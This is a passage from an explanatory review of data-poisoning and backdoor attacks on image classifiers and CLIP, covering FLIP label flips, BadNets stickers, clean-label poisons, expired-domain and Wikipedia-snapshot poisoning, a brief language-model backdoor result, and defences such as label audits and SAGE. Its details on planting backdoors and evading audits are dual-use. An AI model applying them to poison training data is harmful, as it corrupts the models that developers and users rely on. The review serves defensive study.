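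The cruder attack relabels trucks as deer, as a group of annotators might agree to do for a prank. At 3% it lowered clean accuracy as much as FLIP did, so a developer who watched only accuracy could not tell the two attacks apart. But it barely created a backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points, which is what would happen if the network called 23% of all trucks deer, since trucks are a tenth of the test pictures. The attack success rate was also 23%, so the stripes seem to have made little difference. Relabelling all 5,000 trucks raised attack success to 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0% because the network had almost stopped recognising trucks.

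Random clicks would have even less effect. If 3% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly across all classes, only about 17 of the 5,000 trucks would be labelled "deer". Those labels would be unrelated to the stripes, and the correct labels on similar trucks would easily outweigh them.

FLIP's advantage comes from its choice of pictures, which isn't obvious to a person. Jha and colleagues tried picking the trucks whose pixels most resembled the stripes, but with 1,500 flips this raised attack success only from 23% to 32%. FLIP can also flip the labels of pictures that aren't trucks. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks and that 1,209 of the false labels were "deer". An investigator who expected every planted label to follow one pattern would miss some of them.

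### What the attacker needs

FLIP requires access that ordinary crowd workers usually lack. The attacker must have the training pictures before submitting labels, control the labels of particular pictures, and be able to add the trigger to a picture once the classifier is in use. The computation takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Knowing the developer's exact network matters less. Labels designed with a ResNet-32 gave 98.0% attack success on a ResNet-18 and 63.0% on VGG-19, a much larger network. Attack success was 40.2% when the developer trained only the final layer of a pretrained vision transformer, so pretrained features weakened this attack but didn't prevent it. The trigger also matters. Small patches in all four corners worked as well as the stripes, but changing three pixels gave only 29.9% attack success.

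How much access the attacker has to the pictures matters a great deal. Jha and colleagues tested an attacker who had only a random part of CIFAR-10 and could change labels only in that part, again flipping 1,500 labels.

| Share of pictures the attacker has | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 98.5% |

A group that labels a random fifth of the pictures, with one label per picture, roughly matches the first row and would do no better than the crude prank. It might do better if it could download the whole dataset and use it to plan the attack, but the experiment did not test this. Majority voting would make the attack harder, because the group would also have to outvote honest workers on the pictures it had chosen. A single contractor who labels everything would face none of these difficulties.

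Labels can also come from another model, and an attacker who controls that model can return probabilities instead of single classes. Jha and colleagues adapted FLIP to this case. Mixing 80% of each true label with 20% of the attacker's label gave a 99.0% attack success rate. Labels from a model with an ordinary backdoor did not pass the backdoor on, so the attacker has to design the labels to plant one.

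### Searching for planted labels in the wrong place

A label audit might seem well suited to FLIP, since the pictures are intact and only the labels are wrong. Dey and Islam tested this. One of their checks compares each picture with the 20 pictures most similar to it and measures how many of them carry a different label:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of 20 neighbours of picture $i$, $y_i$ is that picture's label, and the term in the sum is one if a neighbour's label differs from $y_i$ and zero if it matches. A picture of a dog labelled "cat" should score close to one, because its neighbours are mostly correctly labelled pictures of dogs.

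The result depends on which pictures the software treats as similar. It compares their features, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each picture. Dey and Islam changed only the network that supplied the features, keeping the check and the labels the same. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen false label a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

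| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs labelled as cats |
|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the false labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, trained on other pictures without labels | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

With features from the attacked network, the check was hardly better than guessing. That network had learned to fit the false labels, so its features for the mislabelled dogs resembled those for cats. The last row, which uses a network trained on correct labels, rules out the explanation that a ResNet-32 can't learn good features for this task. Using such a network isn't a practical defence, because a developer who had the correct labels would have nothing to audit.

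The attacked network's loss was also a poor way to find the false labels. To catch 90% of the mislabelled dogs by deleting the pictures with the highest loss, a developer would also have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled pictures, more than half the dataset. This figure doesn't apply directly to Co-teaching and DivideMix, which also rely on loss but measure it during training, when the network may not yet have fitted the false labels.

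### What deletion costs and what survives it

Dey and Islam deleted pictures with suspicious labels and retrained the classifier to see whether removing them changed its behaviour. Their best method compared each picture's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class, and flagged pictures that resembled another class more than the one they were labelled as. To limit the influence of the planted false labels, they left out the least typical fifth of each class when calculating its average.

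They compared it with SPECTRE, a defence that looks for pictures whose features in the attacked network are unusual. Jha and colleagues had recommended SPECTRE after finding that it nearly removed their backdoor.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
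| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the attack on trucks, but it deleted a fifth of the training data. The class averages worked better while deleting only 6%, and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. To catch 90% of the labels planted on trucks, the class averages delete 69 correctly labelled pictures and SPECTRE deletes 8,555. This comparison assumes that the developer doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted. If SPECTRE were given the target class, it would be about as efficient as the class averages on dogs.

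The class averages removed the backdoor completely for only one of the four pairs of classes. For the other three (car to truck, cat to dog and dog to cat), 24% to 25% of attacked pictures were still classified as the attacker's class. Some of the dog-to-cat errors are ordinary confusion, since a network trained on correct labels also classified 6.1% of striped dog pictures as cats.

Dey and Islam suggest that the difference depends on whether the attacker can find pictures whose false labels would match those of their neighbours. For each pair of classes, they counted the pictures that could take the false label and still match at least half of their neighbours. There were none for truck to deer, 72 for car to truck, 82 for cat to dog and 265 for dog to cat. But among the last three pairs, the count didn't predict how much of the attack survived, and the result for pairs with a count of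 zero comes from one example, truck to deer.

### A good detection score can mislead

The neighbour check had a higher AUROC on dogs than the class averages (0.967 against 0.951), but it protected the classifier less. With the same number of deletions, the attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time after the neighbour check, compared with 25.7% after the class averages. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in ImageNet, had an AUROC of 0.959 and left an attack success rate of 67.3%.

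AUROC can mislead here because it depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, while a developer deletes only the few thousand most suspicious ones. With an AUROC of 0.95, the average false label still has about 2,400 correct labels ranked above it. Every false label could have about 2,400 correct ones above it, or most could be at the very top and a few far down. Deleting the top of the list removes many more false labels in the second case.

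An attacker who knows the audit can also plan around it. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who chose dog images whose false labels would look ordinary in a check against the class averages. That check detected only 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour check detected 58.5%. The neighbour check was also harder to evade, because the attacker could find only five flips that stayed below its threshold, compared with 579 for the class averages.

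Finding more of the flips didn't always help. In one comparison, the classifier was only about two points less vulnerable after a check that caught 45.0% of them than after one that caught 28.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in three runs. But hiding the flips made the attacks far less successful than ordinary FLIP, even without any deletions.

Jha and colleagues reported 99.9% attack success with patches in all four corners of a picture. Dey and Islam got 32.4%, but they put a patch in only one corner, so their experiment wasn't a true repeat. Jha and colleagues had used four patches because training software often crops pictures at random, which can cut off a corner.

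Dey and Islam list several other limits. They used one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one rate of false labels. They only deleted pictures and did not try correcting their labels or giving them less weight. Their simulated attacker chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the whole attack to escape the audit, so a more determined attacker could do better.

The first limitation listed is the audit's reliance on DINOv2. The model had never seen CIFAR-10's labels, but it had learned from similar web images and could already classify CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours. Medical scans or satellite images may be too unfamiliar for it to group correctly, which would leave the audit with little useful information.

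## Experiments with tampered images contributed by the public

People who supply pictures, unlike those who only label them, can also tamper with the pictures. Researchers call each planted example a poison. In most experiments, they put the poisons directly into the training data and measure the effect on the classifier, without considering how an outsider would get them there.

### A sticker that turns a stop sign into a speed limit

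In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs. Their dataset had 8,612 images and three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted an image about the size of a sticky note onto each sign, and labelled the copies "speed limit". The network could still learn ordinary stop signs from the original pictures. Because only the pasted image distinguished the copies from the originals, the network learned to treat it as evidence of a speed-limit sign.

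| | Ordinary network | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits | not tested | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

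The sticker alone doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers put the yellow square on signs of all three classes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell only to 82%. A network trained to give random wrong answers for stickered signs classified 1.3% of them correctly. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified their photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

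Gu and colleagues don't say how many sign pictures they altered. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the attack worked when altered pictures made up 10% of the training data. They were also testing the threat from a dishonest company hired to train a network, rather than from members of the public. For some of the digit attacks they had to adjust the training settings, which a member of the public couldn't do.

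### A correct label on a misleading picture

A false label can expose an attack, because a reviewer may notice that it doesn't match the picture. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used only correct labels. They aimed to make a classifier misclassify one chosen test picture without changing that picture.

Suppose the attacker wants a particular picture of a fish, $t$, to come out as "dog". They start from a picture of a dog, $b$, and search for an altered version $p$ that minimises

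$$\lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

over all possible pictures $x$. Here $f$ gives the features that a pretrained network computes for a picture. The first term pulls the features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person who sees the result labels it "dog", correctly. When the developer trains a new final layer, that layer has to put the altered dog among the dogs, and the fish has almost the same features, so it usually ends up there too.

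Shafahi and colleagues added one tampered picture to 1,800 ordinary pictures of dogs and fish. They repeated the attack for 1,099 different test pictures, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on clean test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attacker needed to know the pretrained network, which is often public, but not the developer's other training pictures.

The attack's perfect score depended on the small dataset. The final layer had 2,048 features and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned image. The attack was also much harder when the developer retrained the whole network. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a single altered frog image, retraining changed the earlier layers so that the image's features resembled those of other frogs again, while the features of the target, an aeroplane, still resembled those of other aeroplanes.

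To overcome this, the researchers made 50 poisons from different pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each. With birds as targets and dogs as poisons, about 60% of attacks succeeded. The network classified target aeroplanes as frogs 53% of the time when the researchers chose the targets at random, and 70% when they chose the ones it had classified with the least confidence. The network was small and classified only 74.5% of test pictures correctly before the attack.

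### False captions in image-text data

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions that software collects from the web, usually without anyone checking that they match. Such a model turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

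Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired one chosen picture with several captions about an unrelated class, such as basketball. The model can fit a false pair by moving its numerical representation of the picture towards that of the caption, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the picture's. Carlini and Terzis needed varied captions to encourage the first, because moving one picture is easier than moving many different captions.

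Three falsely captioned pictures in a dataset of 3 million made the model assign a picture chosen by the attacker to the attacker's class, one of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. The researchers also created a backdoor by putting a small checkered patch on 300 different pictures and giving them false captions. The model then assigned new pictures with the patch to the attacker's class about half the time. Neither attack significantly lowered accuracy on untampered pictures.

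Filters that remove exact duplicates would miss the same picture submitted three times, because faint noise makes the copies different. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Models with 1 million weights never learned the patch, while those with 30 million learned it reliably.

### Do the attacks survive realistic training?

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argued that many attacks had worked only under favourable conditions. They repeated four attacks that use correctly labelled pictures, including the one by Shafahi and colleagues, then changed the experiments one step at a time.

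In the original conditions, Shafahi's attack succeeded 92% of the time and a related attack, Convex Polytope, 88%. With data augmentation, in which the training program randomly flips and crops pictures, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Most developers use augmentation, but the original tests of both attacks did not. A third attack dropped from 69% to as low as 18% when the researchers replaced an old network design with a ResNet-18. Some poisoned images that were meant to be inconspicuous were easy to spot, including a picture of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

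These results are good evidence that the four attacks are not very effective, but some newer ones work better. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested three attacks on the benchmark Schwarzschild's team designed, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Without a defence, Shafahi's method succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to Convex Polytope, succeeded in 95% to 100%. Gradient Matching, which works on networks trained from scratch, succeeded in 75% to 100%.

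Han and colleagues also tested four backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled pictures, again with 500 poisoned pictures. Even when they trained the networks with random crops and flips, the attacks succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time, with clean accuracy near 95%. One of the attacks, Narcissus, doesn't require the attacker to know the rest of the training data. Realistic training doesn't stop every attack, but 500 pictures are 1% of this dataset, which is a large share for one contributor.

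*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses something the pictures already show as the trigger, but it assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, which is far more access than a contributor has. Abbasi and colleagues report that real objects such as sunglasses and stickers can work as backdoor triggers, but that the results depend on placement, camera angle and image quality.

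### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider can get tampered images into a large dataset. Many image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Later downloads will then pair the new pictures with the old captions.

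LAION-400M lists about 400 million pictures, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the dataset, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. They bought several domains from each of ten datasets to count downloads, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The researchers returned only error messages, so they didn't corrupt anyone's data.

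To estimate the possible harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Someone who buys domains can't change the captions, so they used addresses whose captions already mentioned the target class. The model then misclassified the chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, 1,000 replacements made a filter for sexual content flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. The domains for each attack would have cost up to $1,000, so the $60 estimate is not the price of a successful attack.

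The study showed that outsiders could get pictures into the data, and that they could change a model trained in a laboratory. It did not show harm to any deployed model. Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements.

The second method exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. The snapshot software goes through articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually tell to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. From past editing records, they estimated that false edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves and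 acknowledged that editing limits and bans would probably lower the figure. This method mainly threatens text data, although some image datasets include pictures from Wikipedia.

Dataset creators can prevent the domain attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets now do so. However, hashes also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files.

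### Does the share or the number of poisons matter?

Papers usually report the share of the training data that an attacker controls. Attacks become harder as datasets grow if their success depends on that share, but a larger dataset gives no protection if a fixed number of tampered images is enough.

| Attack | Poisons | Training examples | Share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled picture, final layer trained | 1 | 1,801 | 0.06% | 100% |
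| Correctly labelled pictures, whole network trained | 50 | about 50,000 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| False captions for one picture | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| False captions for one picture | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Patch and false captions | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | about 50% |
| Replaced web pictures, simulated | 1,000 | about 400 million | 0.00025% | 60% |

These experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. For example, the last one used far more poisoned images than the attack with three, but the attacker couldn't choose their captions, and fewer replacements might have been enough.

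Carlini and Terzis ran a more controlled test by keeping the number of patched pictures at 300 and changing the size of the dataset. They measured the backdoor's strength by the similarity between the model's representations of two patched pictures, which closely tracks attack success. The backdoor was about as strong with 3 million examples as with 50,000, although the share of patched pictures had fallen from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 patched pictures, it stayed strong up to a million examples and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise warn that attacks using the same share of poisoned examples can have very different success rates on datasets of different sizes.

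The formula from Hardt and colleagues' work on collective action suggests why the number can matter more. Let $n$ be the number of planted examples and $m$ the number of ordinary examples that already contain the trigger. The formula then becomes

$$S \ge 1 - \Delta\,\frac{m}{n}$$

where $S$ is the attack's success rate and $\Delta$ is at most one. The total size of the dataset no longer appears. If nobody else's pictures contain the patch, $m$ is zero, and adding ordinary pictures does nothing to contradict the attacker. If the trigger is a pair of glasses, $m$ grows with the dataset and the attacker needs proportionally more poisons. The same is true of plain false labels.

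A real network, unlike the ideal classifier in the formula, has to be trained on the trigger often enough to learn it. This may be why 75 patched pictures were too few in the largest datasets.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a similar pattern in language models. About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on much more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This result supports the idea that the number of planted examples matters, but it doesn't give a threshold for image classifiers.

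### Uploaders who poison their own photos

Some people tamper with pictures to protect themselves. Companies collect face photos from the web to train recognition systems, and *Fawkes* (2020) offered a program that makes small changes to photos before their owners post them. A system trained on the altered photos learns to associate the person's name with features that their real face doesn't have. It should fail to recognise the person in an unaltered photo, such as one from a security camera. The name on each altered photo is still correct, so this too is poisoning with correct labels.

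The program's creators reported complete protection against systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, but acknowledged that later technology might defeat their method. By April 2021, people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) replied that the protection could not last. Once a company has collected a photo, the owner can't change it, but the company can keep trying new models on it. The protection therefore has to work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against MagFace, a recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool, failed against a system based on CLIP, a model released in the same month as LowKey.

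A company can also overcome these tools without waiting for a better model. Since the tools are public, it can run them on photos of other people and train its system to match each person's altered and unaltered photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the people in a dataset of 530 celebrities, and the resulting system resisted both tools. They could also detect altered photos almost perfectly. They worried most that people might trust the software and post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

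This doesn't contradict the original results, which concerned the systems of 2020. But it means a successful test on current systems is weak evidence of how long someone's photos will stay protected.

Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago group as Fawkes, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong appearance for a word. It does not target image classifiers.

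### Cleaning data with a few verified examples

A company that wants to detect Fawkes photos can make as many examples as it likes, but a developer facing an unknown attacker may have only a few confirmed poisons, or none. Audits for planted labels, such as those FLIP produces, don't solve this problem because they look for labels that don't match their images.

Han and colleagues designed SAGE for developers who have a few examples of each kind. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, it used 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained separately on CIFAR-100 computes features for every picture. SAGE then estimates the probability that picture $i$ is a poison by

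$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sums run over the verified pictures. The number $s_{ij}$ measures how similar picture $i$ is to verified picture $j$, and $g_j$ is one if $j$ is a poison and zero if it is clean. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. If the two poisons receive 60% of the total weight, the estimate is 0.6, and SAGE deletes any picture whose estimate is at least 0.5. SAGE doesn't train on the 22 pictures, so it can't overfit them.

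SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in the three attacks on single test pictures, and reduced the attacks' success rates to between 0% and 5%. It deleted less than 2% of the training data, although between a third and a half of the deleted pictures were clean. EPIC, an older defence, also reduced one attack's success rate to 5%, but it deleted about 20,000 pictures, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

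Clean accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points after SAGE, and fell most in networks trained from scratch. The pictures SAGE deleted probably don't account for most of this loss, because accuracy fell about as much with another defence that deleted only about 200 pictures in the same experiments.

SAGE was less effective against the four backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time. A defence called FLARE cut their success rate to 10% or less, but its classifiers labelled only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures correctly. All four backdoors used a fixed trigger. Abbasi and colleagues found that many older defences work against a fixed patch but work poorly when the trigger changes from picture to picture. These experiments don't show whether SAGE would do better against changing triggers.

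SAGE deleted about 200 clean pictures when Han and colleagues gave it two verified clean pictures from each class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they chose the verified clean pictures at random. An attacker could also try to make poisoned pictures look more like the verified clean ones.

Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest requirement. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind. A developer might get confirmed examples from an investigation after an attack, but a developer who doesn't suspect an attack would have none.
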